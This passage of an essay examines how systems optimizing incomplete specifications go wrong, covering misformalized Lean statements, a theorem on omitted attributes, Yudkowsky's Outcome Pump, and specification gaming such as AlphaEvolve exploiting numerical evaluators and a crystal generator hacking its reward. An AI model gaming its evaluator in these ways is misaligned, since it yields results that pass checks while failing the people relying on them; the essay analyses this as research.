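| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source relies on something that experts assume | 23 |
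| Source | Reporting | The problem changes as people copy it from one publication to the next | 15 |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a mathematical mistake | 1 |

Translation errors make up 87 percent of the total. Most are ordinary slips, unlike the undecidable ambiguities that Bastounis and colleagues constructed. For instance, one contributor defined a polynomial with odd coefficients by requiring every coefficient to be odd. Lean gives a polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and those above its degree are 0, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition. The corrected version requires odd coefficients only up to the degree.

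Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a problem with errors in both its English source and its Lean translation. It concerns whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy. Writing u for y − 2x turns the equation into u² − 3x² = 1, whose solutions come from u + x√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ. For n = 1 this gives u = 2 and x = 1, so y = 4, and both sides of the original equation equal 16. The English source swapped u and x and printed x + u√3, which for n = 1 gives x = 2 and y = 5, making the two sides 28 and 40. The Lean version copied the swap and also did not specify that u means y − 2x. Correcting only the Lean version to match the English would still have left a false statement.

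The missing assumptions in the *Annals* papers mostly concern extreme cases. A theorem of Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials of degree n is false for n = 2, which the paper does not exclude. An inequality by Larry Guth and James Maynard may fail when a quantity T equals exactly 1. Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao did not mention that a certain set must be nonempty. These are leading mathematicians, and their papers had passed review at one of the strictest journals in the field. The omissions survived because readers know that nobody cares about the empty set and supply such conditions themselves, which a prover with no model of people has no basis for doing.

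Some omissions are harder to fill in than these. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how much authors in certain fields leave to convention. Authors may assume, without saying so, that their functions are measurable, a technical condition needed for calculating averages. Or they may refer to "the solution" of a differential equation, which can mean a smooth function that satisfies the equation at every point or one of several looser notions. The definitions in the paper do not always make clear which one they meant.

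Writing a formal version of a problem can improve the original. Problem 978 on the Erdős problems website, a collection of questions posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, asked whether infinitely many values of a polynomial of degree k are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. When k is 3, no prime could divide such a value, so it would have to be 1 or −1, and the polynomial takes those values only finitely often. The question also has a trivial answer if some prime raised to the power k − 2 divides every value. After several attempts at formalization, the website added the conditions that k is greater than 3, that k is not a power of two, and that the polynomial's values do not all share such a divisor.

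Translation errors are the easiest to repair, because someone who knows Lean but not the field can usually find one by rereading the source. Errors involving implicit conventions need a specialist, and an error in the source may need its author. Operators of an AI without human models would probably face more of the harder errors than these figures suggest. The formalizers of known problems started from a published statement that other mathematicians had already read, while an operator with a new task often has only a rough idea.

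### The problem that Erdős wrote down

In November 2025 Aristotle, a prover built by the company Harmonic, proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without human help. The problem had been open for nearly 30 years. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked the Lean community's forum whether the result was a big deal. Buzzard replied that somebody who knew the Erdős problems should first confirm that the formal statement was right.

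Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, answered a few hours later. The proof was correct and settled a question that Erdős had asked in print, but Erdős had asked two versions of it. Both ask whether every large enough whole number is a sum of distinct powers of certain fixed bases. The easier version allows 1, the zeroth power of each base, in the sums. Erdős posed the harder version in a 1996 paper with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Li. The easier version, which Aristotle proved, appeared in two little-known problem collections in 1997 under Erdős's name alone.

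Erdős died in 1996, so nobody can ask him which version he meant. Bloom thought he might have had the harder version in mind and miswritten it, but called this pure speculation. The 1996 paper is weak evidence against it, because it does not mention the short argument that settles the easier version. This suggests that its authors had overlooked the argument, so Erdős may really have wanted to know the answer to the easier question.

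Ammanamanchi and colleagues classify the case as a misformalization, in which Aristotle exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. Bloom's account supports the narrower claim that the formal statement matched a sentence Erdős had published, but that sentence may not have matched what he meant. More care by the formalizer could not have resolved that doubt. Aristotle met its specification exactly, and only someone with a historian's knowledge of the sources could see that the specification might be wrong. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the formal statement also contained an extra hypothesis that its author had not intended, but Aristotle's proof did not use it.

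The case also shows how long an oddity can go unnoticed when nobody works on the problem. Bloom had copied the problem onto the website without trying to solve it, and doubted that anyone had thought about it seriously. Aristotle's proof was so short that people became suspicious, and they found the second version within hours.

### The Navier–Stokes prize problem

Mathematicians took far more trouble over the wording of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman of Princeton University wrote the official description, which lists four statements, labeled A to D, of which a solver needs to prove only one.

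Alternatives A and B state that the motion stays smooth forever when no outside force acts on the fluid. A concerns infinite space, and B concerns space that repeats periodically. C and D state that the motion can break down in those two settings, but they allow an outside force as long as it is smooth. The two pairs are therefore not exact opposites. If the motion can break down with a force but never does without one, then A and C are both true, and one mathematician could win the prize by proving smoothness and another by proving breakdown.

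OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company gave statements A and B to some groups of AI agents and C and D to others. The agents' proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force that makes it spiral inward, ever faster, until its speed becomes infinite. This proves C and D, but it does not settle whether a fluid can break down with no force acting on it, which many people would have thought was the problem.

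The official wording allows a smooth force, so the proof meets the specification. Some observers still thought the force might disqualify the result. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called it the crux, and read OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize as a sign that the company doubted it had met the criteria. Fefferman, who was in the best position to know what the specification meant, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved."

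The day before the announcement, Tao (2026) noted in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* that experts had also expected breakdown both with and without a force. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had used AI heavily, proved that an unforced fluid can break down, and released a Lean version of the proof. Their theorem is the stronger one because a force of zero is smooth. For ten weeks, though, a solver had satisfied the official problem while its most natural reading, the unforced case, remained open.

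The specification held up as well as it did because Fefferman's description requires both the force and the solution to be smooth. If the force did not have to be smooth, a solver could apply an infinite one. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already found singularities in related equations by combining infinitely many layers of flow, each with a smooth force, but the combined force could lose its smoothness, so their work fell short of the prize. If the solution did not have to be smooth, the problem would already have been solved, because Jean Leray had proved 66 years earlier, in 1934, that solutions exist in a generalized sense.

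Even so, the formal statement leaves out what many mathematicians value most. Tao called solving such problems "only a proxy goal" for developing mathematical understanding. On the day the unforced result appeared, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it and two other new theorems by how far people had digested them. Alpöge's proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last. It was an enormous file that an internal AI model had generated entirely in Lean, and mathematicians still had to work out its strategy. A formal statement can require a proof to be correct, but nobody knows how to write a condition requiring it to be illuminating.

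A similar gap appears when a problem asks for an answer as well as a proof. If the problem asks for the smallest number with some property, a solver could answer "the smallest number with that property", and Lean would accept a proof that this is right. *Formal Conjectures* leaves it to mathematicians, or to AI systems that can reason about the mathematics, to judge whether an answer is meaningful.

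### Definitions that few people have read

Formal specifications appeal to mathematicians partly because they leave people so little to read. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but a reader can learn what it proves from a one-line statement and let the machine check the rest. The statement uses only addition, powers and whole numbers, which Mathlib defines.

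More advanced theorems need more definitions. The main terms in a draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems, rest on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. Anyone checking the statement has to check those lines too. Mathlib itself is a safer foundation because people review each addition and others then build on it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, counts more than 100,000 definitions in it and over 700 contributors.

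Buzzard's Xena post gives a more extreme case. Axiom Math used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including definitions of most of the 26 sporadic groups, the exceptional entries on the list. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it.

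A successful proof shows that the formal statement isn't too strong, but people still have to check that it isn't too weak. If the definitions had left out or garbled one of the sporadic groups, the theorem would be false and no proof would exist. But a list with an extra entry that doesn't belong there would still contain every finite simple group, so a prover could still prove the theorem. An entry broad enough to include every group would make the theorem trivial.

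Sometimes a formal statement covers less than readers assume. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the files do not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean file covers a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with checked Lean code could easily assume the code covered the main theorem.

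### Provers as error detectors

Proof attempts have become one of the best ways to find such faults. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* run AlphaProof on new submissions before accepting them. They also regularly run provers on the whole collection, trying both to prove and to disprove each statement. Most of the results they inspect reveal misformalizations. Erdős problem 918, for instance, concerns the number of colors needed for parts of an infinite graph. A 1968 paper set an upper limit on that number, but a 1969 paper dropped the words "at most". AlphaProof found a trivial solution to a draft based on the 1969 wording. In problem 480, a prover exposed a formalizer's mistake of requiring m, rather than n, to be nonzero.

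AlphaProof receives only the formal statement, so these cases show that a system close to an AI without human models can help with validation if a mathematician examines the strange proofs it finds. That does not always happen. For years, researchers ran provers on miniF2F and gave full credit for proofs of simplified problems. The simplifications remained until Ospanov and colleagues compared the Lean statements with the original questions.

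Software engineers have a partial version of this check. Ammanamanchi and colleagues cite studies of industrial projects in which a substantial share of the problems engineers found while attempting proofs were defects in the specifications. When a program that ought to work fails its proof, the specification may be at fault. The check is weaker when the specification omits something, as with IronFleet's repeated requests, because the proof still succeeds.

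Transit planning and most other engineering offer fewer ways to notice a faulty specification. Mathematicians often know whether to expect a conjecture to be true, so a disproof surprises them, but an objective function is neither true nor false. If its constraints contradict each other, the solver will report that no design satisfies them, much as a prover would report a disproof. But if a constraint is missing, the solver returns a network with a good score. Planners might be suspicious of a network that costs half as much as any before it, just as mathematicians distrust a one-page proof of an old conjecture. But planners also hoped the system would find a large improvement, so they can't tell from the score alone whether it found a better design or a gap in the specification.

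Mathematicians also have many small facts that everyone agrees on. About 2,100 of the statements in *Formal Conjectures* are tests, which check that a new definition gives the expected result in a simple case. A planner can similarly test an objective by scoring existing networks, but people disagree about which networks are good. Like the agreement score for rewards, this test also misses anything the examples have in common. If every existing network leaves room for ambulances at level crossings, scoring them will not show that the objective ignores ambulances.

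Mistakes in mathematics are also easy to fix. When a prover settles the wrong statement, the maintainers correct the statement and run the prover again, which takes some computing time. Planners can repeat a search as easily, but only while the design is still on a computer. A simulation there includes just the effects that somebody chose to model.

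## What happens when an optimizer works from an incomplete specification

A gap in a specification does no damage until a system finds a harmful result that the specification allows. The last of the four premises is that strong optimization finds such results, sacrificing whatever the specification leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that under certain conditions this must happen and that the harm has no limit.

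### A theorem about omitted attributes

In their model, the world is described by a list of attributes, and people want more of each. A constraint limits which combinations are possible, so at the limit more of one attribute means less of another. The operators give a robot a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what they care about that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step until the proxy objective is as high as the constraint allows. There are no other assumptions about how the robot works, so the results hold for any method of optimization.

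Suppose a city has 12 units of money to divide among a railway's speed, its capacity and quiet for the homes beside the track. Spending x on any of these is worth ln x, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. The city's true utility is the sum of the three logarithms, but the specification covers only speed and capacity. The city starts with a slow, quiet railway, and the optimizer moves money away from quiet.

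| Speed | Capacity | Quiet | Score under the specification | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2.20 | 3.99 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| 5.9 | 5.9 | 0.2 | 3.55 | 1.94 |
| 5.99 | 5.99 | 0.02 | 3.58 | -0.33 |

The optimizer helps at first because the city was spending too much on quiet. With 2 units on speed, a little more money there adds utility at a rate of 1/2 per unit, compared with 1/8 for quiet. At 4, 4 and 4 the rates are equal and true utility peaks. At 5.5, 5.5 and 1, moving more money out of quiet adds 0.18 utility per unit and loses 1. The score keeps rising down the whole table, even after true utility has peaked. The last step adds 0.03 to the score and takes 2.27 off the true utility. The score can never exceed about 3.58, but true utility falls without limit as spending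 on quiet nears zero.

The first theorem explains why the optimizer keeps reducing quiet. If a plan leaves quiet above its lowest possible level, the optimizer can score higher by moving a little money from quiet to speed, so that plan is not the best one. Any plan it settles on must therefore leave every omitted attribute at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that this need not be bad, since the minimum may be tolerable.

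The second theorem says when it is bad. Choose any level of utility, however low. An optimizer with an incomplete objective will end up at or below that level if two conditions hold:

- Moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than the chosen level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The result covers every incomplete objective, so a specification that lists 99 of 100 attributes fails in the same way as one that lists two. The first condition is necessary because, without it, a robot can pursue some incomplete objective to the end while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The condition holds in the railway example because the value of spending more on any attribute shrinks toward zero as spending on it grows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such diminishing returns are enough for the condition to hold if the attributes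 contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and if no attribute becomes almost free to increase.

### When the theorem does not apply

Each assumption fails for some real tasks. If a noise law guaranteed at least 2 units for quiet, the optimizer would stop at 5, 5 and 2, where utility is 3.91. The specification would still be incomplete, but the city would be better off than before the optimizer started.

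The harm also depends on diminishing returns. If every unit of money did the same amount of good wherever the city spent it, every division of the 12 units would be equally good, and neglecting quiet would do no harm.

The model also assumes that people can always get more of one attribute by giving up some of another. But some attributes improve together. For example, an optimizer that installs smoother track so that trains can run faster also makes them quieter.

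The theorem describes where optimization ends, so we can infer little from it about a system that stops early. If the city began at 4, 4 and 4 and let the optimizer move one unit out of quiet, utility would fall only from 4.16 to 4.11.

In the paper's example, a system that recommends online content, the loss is limited. The designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Each is a number, and true utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 of each, for a total of 20. A system that maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement ends with about 7.07 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. The loss stops there because pushing the other two below zero would not allow any more revenue or engagement.

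Strong optimization sacrifices what a specification omits when the things people want compete for a limited resource and an omitted one can fall far. A transit system meets both conditions, because speed, safety, quiet and low fares all compete for money and land. The theorem does not determine how soon the harm begins, which depends on the starting point. A city that already divided its money evenly would lose from the first step. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that some remedies work within their model, such as letting people revise the objective as the robot proceeds.

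### The Outcome Pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). He imagined a device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. It can produce any outcome that is physically possible and not too unlikely, as long as the user can describe that outcome to it.

The user is in a wheelchair, and the user's mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump does not understand English. Its scanners and pattern-matching software let it represent the building and the people in it as objects, but it has no model of what its user wants. The user identifies the mother with a photograph and asks the Pump to maximize her distance from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

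The Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and every goal automatically gives a terrible score to outcomes in which the user presses it. As the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and kills them. Pressing the button was only a proxy for regret, so the penalty doesn't apply when the user wants to press it but can't.

If the user starts again and forbids explosions, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that people never consider the plans they would find appalling, so a request seems much safer to the person making it than it is. He concluded that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality," because each prohibition or correction adds only one more judgment and there are always more to add. For example, the user also cares about the mother's health and how frightened she is, and would accept the death of the family dog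 to save her but would rather avoid it.

In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky objected to readers who took the essay as a claim that a superintelligent AI could not understand human values. The essay is about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much of it has to get into a system's goals. The Pump is therefore more like an AI without a model of people than like a language model, which has at least learned that people do not want their mothers killed.

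One reply is that no engineering tool searches every possible future. A program that plans an escape route chooses only among corridors and stairs, so nobody needs to forbid explosions, and the worst the program can return is a bad route. In the terms of the theorem, a bounded task keeps the omitted attributes from falling far. Yudkowsky allowed for this. He described some genies as too weak or unintelligent to be dangerous, and he worried most about wishes that are long-term or wide in scope.

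The reply is partly right. Bounding a task limits what the system can search through, but the results can still have wide effects. A drug-design program that can change only the atoms in a molecule has a very narrow task, yet patients will swallow the molecule. Operators also have to choose the bounds, and tighter bounds exclude more of the unusual designs that would make a powerful system worth building.

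### Trivial results

Optimizers working from incomplete specifications have produced useless results that satisfy the task as written, fragile results that depend on something nobody modeled, and results with harmful side effects. Useless results are the easiest to find in the technical literature.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs. A language model writes variations on a program, and an evaluator, which is code that the user usually supplies, runs and scores each one. The best programs become the starting point for the next round. The language model learned from human writing, so AlphaEvolve as a whole has some model of people. But the evaluator's scores alone determine which programs survive, so the evaluator serves as the specification.

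Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. One came from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that cover a square grid while leaving exactly one uncovered cell in each row and column. In their written instructions, the researchers asked for a method that works for every grid size, but their evaluator tested only sizes that are perfect squares, such as 9, 16 and 25. The score influenced the result more than the instructions did, and AlphaEvolve found a program that is optimal for perfect squares but inconsistent for other sizes.

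The researchers often had to block trivial answers in advance. For example, they looked for a counterexample to Sidorenko's conjecture, which proposes a lower limit on how often certain patterns appear in a network. A perfectly uniform network meets the limit exactly, so a search for violations tends to settle there. The researchers therefore added a penalty for networks close to uniform.

Another problem asks whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. A polygon with some corners crowded together has several almost equal distances, so it would score well without being a counterexample. The researchers therefore made the score worse for polygons with very short sides. They knew the subject well enough to expect both loopholes, but the searches still did not find a counterexample to either conjecture.

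*Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator* (2026) describes a system that proposes new crystals and earns a reward for stable ones. The reward compares a crystal's energy with the energies of known materials made from the same elements, and grows without limit the further the crystal's energy falls below theirs. Where the reference data are sparse, an unremarkable crystal can look extremely stable. The system learned to score well by proposing crystals made of a single element, a trivial result that the researchers had not blocked.

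The researchers responded by withholding the reward where reference data are sparse and by penalizing every single-element crystal. The penalty closes the gap but makes the specification unsound, because it would also apply to good results such as diamond, which is a single-element crystal.

A trivial result usually costs only the time it takes to notice, which for Aristotle's proof of Erdős problem 124 was a few hours.

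### Fragile results

Fragile results are harder to notice because they pass the test. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an attempt to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady frequency. Engineers normally set the frequency with a capacitor. Layzell gave an evolutionary algorithm ten transistors and a board of programmable switches, and asked for an oscillator that ran at 25,000 cycles per second without capacitors. The algorithm wired up each candidate circuit on the real board, measured its output and kept the circuits that scored best.

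Transistors rarely oscillate by chance, so early candidates all did badly when they were scored only on oscillation. To get evolution started, Layzell also rewarded a strong output signal, even if it was only noise. Layzell foresaw that a circuit might score well by picking up the hum of British mains electricity, at 50 cycles per second, instead of oscillating, so the score ignored any frequency below 60.

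Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency, but some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. In those circuits, tracks on the printed circuit board acted as an aerial, and the transistors amplified radio signals from nearby computers. The signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds of the test, which was long enough to earn a good score.

Some of the working oscillators were also fragile. A few stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors in one typical oscillator with nominally identical ones changed its frequency by as much as 30 percent. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected to them.

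An evolutionary algorithm has no model of people or of anything else. A much more capable AI without human models would understand the physics, and could predict that the radio signal would disappear when the computers were switched off. But this knowledge would not solve the problem, because the score did not require the circuit to work in another room. The specification left out what the circuit was for. Bird and Layzell, who were interested in how new senses evolve, regarded the radio as a success, but an engineer who needed an oscillator would have thrown it away.

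Structural engineers face a similar risk when they leave out a load case, a set of forces that a structure must withstand. Suppose a platform rests on two steel posts, each 3 meters tall and 3 meters apart, with hinged joints. The specification lists only a 10-tonne weight pressing straight down. A diagonal brace between the posts carries none of that weight, so an optimizer that minimizes steel removes it, and the platform collapses at the first sideways push. If the posts and brace are sized for strength alone, a brace that can resist a half-tonne push needs only about a tenth as much steel as the posts.

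The first theorem applies to the design of steel structures. Material that does not help with a listed load has no effect on the score, so the optimizer reduces it to its minimum, zero. Older structures often survive loads their designers never considered, because the designers used more material than they needed. Optimization removes that spare material and the protection it gave against loads missing from the specification.

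AlphaEvolve's evaluators had the same weakness in pure mathematics. In the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, the evaluator estimated functions' scores by numerical integration, which approximates the area under a function from its values at many separate points. A function that equals 1 at exactly those points and 0 everywhere else would appear to have an area of 1, although its true area is 0. AlphaEvolve always eventually found some highly irregular function that exploited the method and got an impossibly high score. In later experiments, the researchers restricted the search to simple step functions, where this trick does not work.

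Another problem was to find the fewest triangles a network can contain for a given number of links. Mathematicians already know the answer, which forms a curve made of arcs that bulge upward. The evaluator took 100 points from AlphaEvolve, joined them with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with a smaller area counting as better. A straight line between two points on one of these arcs passes below it, through combinations of links and triangles that no network can have. AlphaEvolve chose its points so that the lines cut off as much area as possible, and it scored better than the theoretical optimum. The researchers then replaced the straight lines with lines that provably never dip below the curve.

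The researchers caught both mistakes quickly because they knew what scores were possible. A surprising result can also be right. In another problem, they thought they knew the full range of cases in which an inequality about polynomials holds, but AlphaEvolve's results suggested that the range was slightly wider. They found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of the problem's conditions. In mathematics, they could work out whether a surprise came from an error in the evaluator or in their own beliefs.

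A stronger search makes such errors more common among the best results. Suppose an evaluator wrongly gives a high score to one candidate design in 10,000 and correctly gives the same score to one in a million. A search through 100 candidates has about a 1 percent chance of including a wrongly scored design. With the same evaluator, a search through 100 million will find about 10,000 wrongly scored designs and 100 good ones, so about 99 percent of its top results will be errors.

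This happens in drug design when a system optimizes molecules against a model that predicts their properties. *PairIT* (2026) describes a system that searches for better variants of a known molecule, normally with a penalty for differing too much from it. Without the penalty, the system converged on molecules that exploited errors in the property model and had almost nothing in common with the starting molecules. Its success rate fell to 0 percent on a task about whether molecules reach the brain. With the penalty, predicted activity stayed high and the results again resembled the starting molecules. The penalty works because the property model is more reliable for molecules like those it was trained on, but it also rules out good drugs that look very different from the starting molecule.

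### Harmful side effects

A side effect is a change that a system causes but its specification does not mention. In drug design, an AI agent that exploits its evaluator may produce high-scoring molecules that are unstable, toxic or hard to make, according to the survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026). *Fairness Definitions and Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drug Discovery* (2026) describes PaccMannRL, a system whose main reward is a predicted effect on cancer cells, with toxicity predictors as an optional addition. If they are left out, the reward does not distinguish a compound that kills only cancer cells from one that also kills healthy cells.

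These examples are warnings about what can go wrong, and the molecules exist only on computers. Most documented harm from deployed systems comes from other cases. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration, since systems that maximize engagement contribute to clickbait, misinformation and addiction. But a recommender predicts what people will click, so it contains a model of people. It shows that an incomplete objective can do harm at scale, and that some knowledge of people does not prevent harm that the objective ignores.

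In the late 1920s, American chemists looking for a refrigerant that was neither toxic nor flammable chose chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The chemicals met both requirements, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans for decades. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were releasing chlorine that would destroy the ozone layer. The chemists could not have included protecting ozone in their requirements because nobody knew CFCs would affect it. An AI with an excellent model of the atmosphere might have predicted the reaction, but the prediction would not have changed its choice unless its specification mentioned ozone or ultraviolet light.

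### Returning designs and acting in the world

Most of the technical systems in these examples return a design and leave people to decide what to do with it, whereas the Outcome Pump changes the world directly. Returning a design instead of acting on it rules out some failures. A program that only returns an evacuation plan cannot itself blow up a building or stop anyone from pressing a button. Operators can easily discard a bad design, which is why the crystals and impossible functions did no harm.

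The railway example shows one disadvantage of returning designs. If an optimizer shifted real money a little each year, residents would notice the growing noise and could object while utility was still near its peak. A program that finishes before anyone sees its work returns only the final plan, with quiet close to zero. People can then reject the plan, but they have to spot the problem from a description.

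Trivial results usually fail at this stage because someone looks at the design and finds it useless. Fragile results survive if the people checking them use the same test as the optimizer. The crystal researchers' benchmark scored stability with three models, one of which was also part of the reward, and it used the same reference data as the reward. They warned readers to interpret the improvement with this overlap in mind. Only a separate quantum-mechanical calculation had not been used in any reward. Likewise, Layzell found the radio by examining the circuits with an oscilloscope instead of trusting the score.

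Kumar and Garrabrant argued that an AI without human models has learned nothing about what looks good to reviewers, so an independent test has a fair chance of exposing its flaws. Repeated use weakens this protection. If planners reject a design, patch the specification and rerun the search until they find nothing to object to, they filter out only the flaws they can see. This can happen even if the system never models the planners.

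Harmful side effects are the failures that a design-only system is least able to prevent, because they begin after people have approved the design. A reviewer in 1930 who checked the design of a CFC molecule against the specification would have approved it, and laboratory tests would have confirmed that it was neither toxic nor flammable.

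## Using AI that does model people to write the specifications

Operators do not have to write specifications alone. Language models have learned from human text what people usually want from a railway or a sorting program, so one of them could turn a short request into a formal specification for a system that has no model of people. For a new transit network, the work would go like this:

1. The operator describes the task in ordinary language.
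2. A language model, acting as translator, drafts a formal specification. It adds requirements that the operator did not mention, such as doors wide enough for a wheelchair and a route that avoids the cemetery.
3. The operator corrects the draft and approves it.
4. An AI without human models, acting as solver, searches for a design that satisfies the specification.
5. Software verifies the design, and the operator decides whether to build it.

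In this arrangement, only the translator models people. The solver still acts on the specification alone, so an omission is as dangerous as before. But operators may now be able to write complete specifications, because they have an assistant with extensive knowledge of what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant doubted that anyone could automate the writing of specifications without modeling people, and here a separate system that does model people does the writing.

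Councilman and colleagues built something similar on a small scale. Their system, Astrogator, works with Ansible, a language administrators use to configure computers. It turns the user's request into a query in a formal language that reads much like English, and the user confirms that the query matches what they meant. A language model then writes the Ansible code, and a verifier accepts the code only if it satisfies the query. A user can confirm a request to install the Python package numpy without knowing that Debian Linux calls it python3-numpy and doesn't allow Python's own installer to add it for the whole system, but the verifier must account for both facts. On 21 tasks, the verifier proved that correct code was correct in 83 percent of cases and caught incorrect code in 92 percent.

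Those figures measure verification but not translation. In their formal account, Councilman and colleagues assume that an oracle translates the user's description into the query that best matches it, but real translators are less reliable.

### Asking about examples

Operators who cannot read a formal specification can do little to correct it. In the experiment by Siu, Leahy and Mann, people judged only 45 percent of specifications correctly. TiCoder, a tool that Lahiri describes, has users judge examples instead. A language model writes several candidate programs for a request, along with some tests, and TiCoder prioritizes tests that some candidates pass and others fail. The user marks each test "yes", "no" or "undefined", and TiCoder discards the programs that conflict with the answers.

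For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", one proposed test is that the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. A user who marks it "no" wants each shared number once. If six of ten candidate programs return a single 2 and four return both, a "no" removes the four and a "yes" removes the six. A test on which all ten agree would remove none of them.

In a controlled study, 15 professional developers judged whether AI-written code was correct. They were right 40 percent of the time without TiCoder and 84 percent with it, and the work took less mental effort. The study was small, and its benchmark problems were far simpler than a transit network, but such a large improvement from a few yes-or-no questions is encouraging.

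TiCoder's questions can cover only differences among the programs its language model writes. If ten draft objectives for a railway all leave out ambulances at level crossings, they will give the same result on every example that involves ambulances, and the operator will never get a question about them.

Language models can also write conditions without asking anyone. In research that Lahiri surveys, models wrote postconditions for Java functions from descriptions of them. When tested on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects, the postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that Daikon, an older tool for inferring such conditions, had missed. That is useful for finding bugs, but a solver would have many ways to satisfy such a weak specification with incorrect code.

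### What AI-written specifications leave out

Newer models write better specifications and tend to make different mistakes. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview and other models on writing specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. Only 78 percent of Gemini's specifications were valid Rocq, and 28 percent passed every test. The models' main problem was using notation that does not exist, rather than misjudging what the program should do. *TLA+-Bench* (2026) found that every model also wrote valid specifications far more often than correct ones in TLA+, another specification language. Some of this gap came from naming errors. For example, one specification failed partly because the model had called its main formula "Spec" when the checking software expected "HC".

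*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) tested a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on 500 real problems that users had reported in open-source software. The researchers first used AI to build a correct formal specification for each problem, working from the known fix and its tests. In one case, a plotting library was cutting off part of a histogram. The specification required the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second condition, a box a thousand times too large would have passed.

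| What Claude Opus 4.8 had to work with | Problems resolved |
|---|---|
| The report alone | 85.0% |
| The report and a verifier, with a specification that Claude wrote itself | 83.8% to 85.6% |
| The report and the location of the faulty code | 88.2% |
| The report, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0% to 96.2% |

The ranges cover three verification tools. A correct specification helped a great deal, and only part of the gain came from showing Claude where to look, but the specifications Claude wrote itself did not help.

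In a separate test, three AI auditors examined specifications that Claude wrote from the report and the existing code. On average, 56 percent passed. Few failed because they accepted buggy versions of the functions they described. About 13 percent would have rejected correct code, and 42.5 percent covered too little of the task. A repair often involves several functions, and Claude tended to specify some of them correctly and leave the others out. People make the same mistake, as the spacecraft records and IronFleet's repeated requests show.

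Better specifications were associated with better repairs. When Claude wrote both the specification and the repair, 92 percent of its specifications failed the audit for problems that it did not resolve, compared with 51 percent for problems that it did. The auditors were language models, so these rates are approximate. The correct specifications also came from known fixes, which an operator with a new task would not have, so the experiment shows how much a correct specification helps but not how to get one.

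### Where Safeguarded AI stands

Proofs are becoming much easier to obtain than good specifications. In October 2026 Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reported the length of the proofs. Nobody will read them all, and nobody needs to if the verifier is sound, but people do need to know which properties Claude proved and what it assumed.

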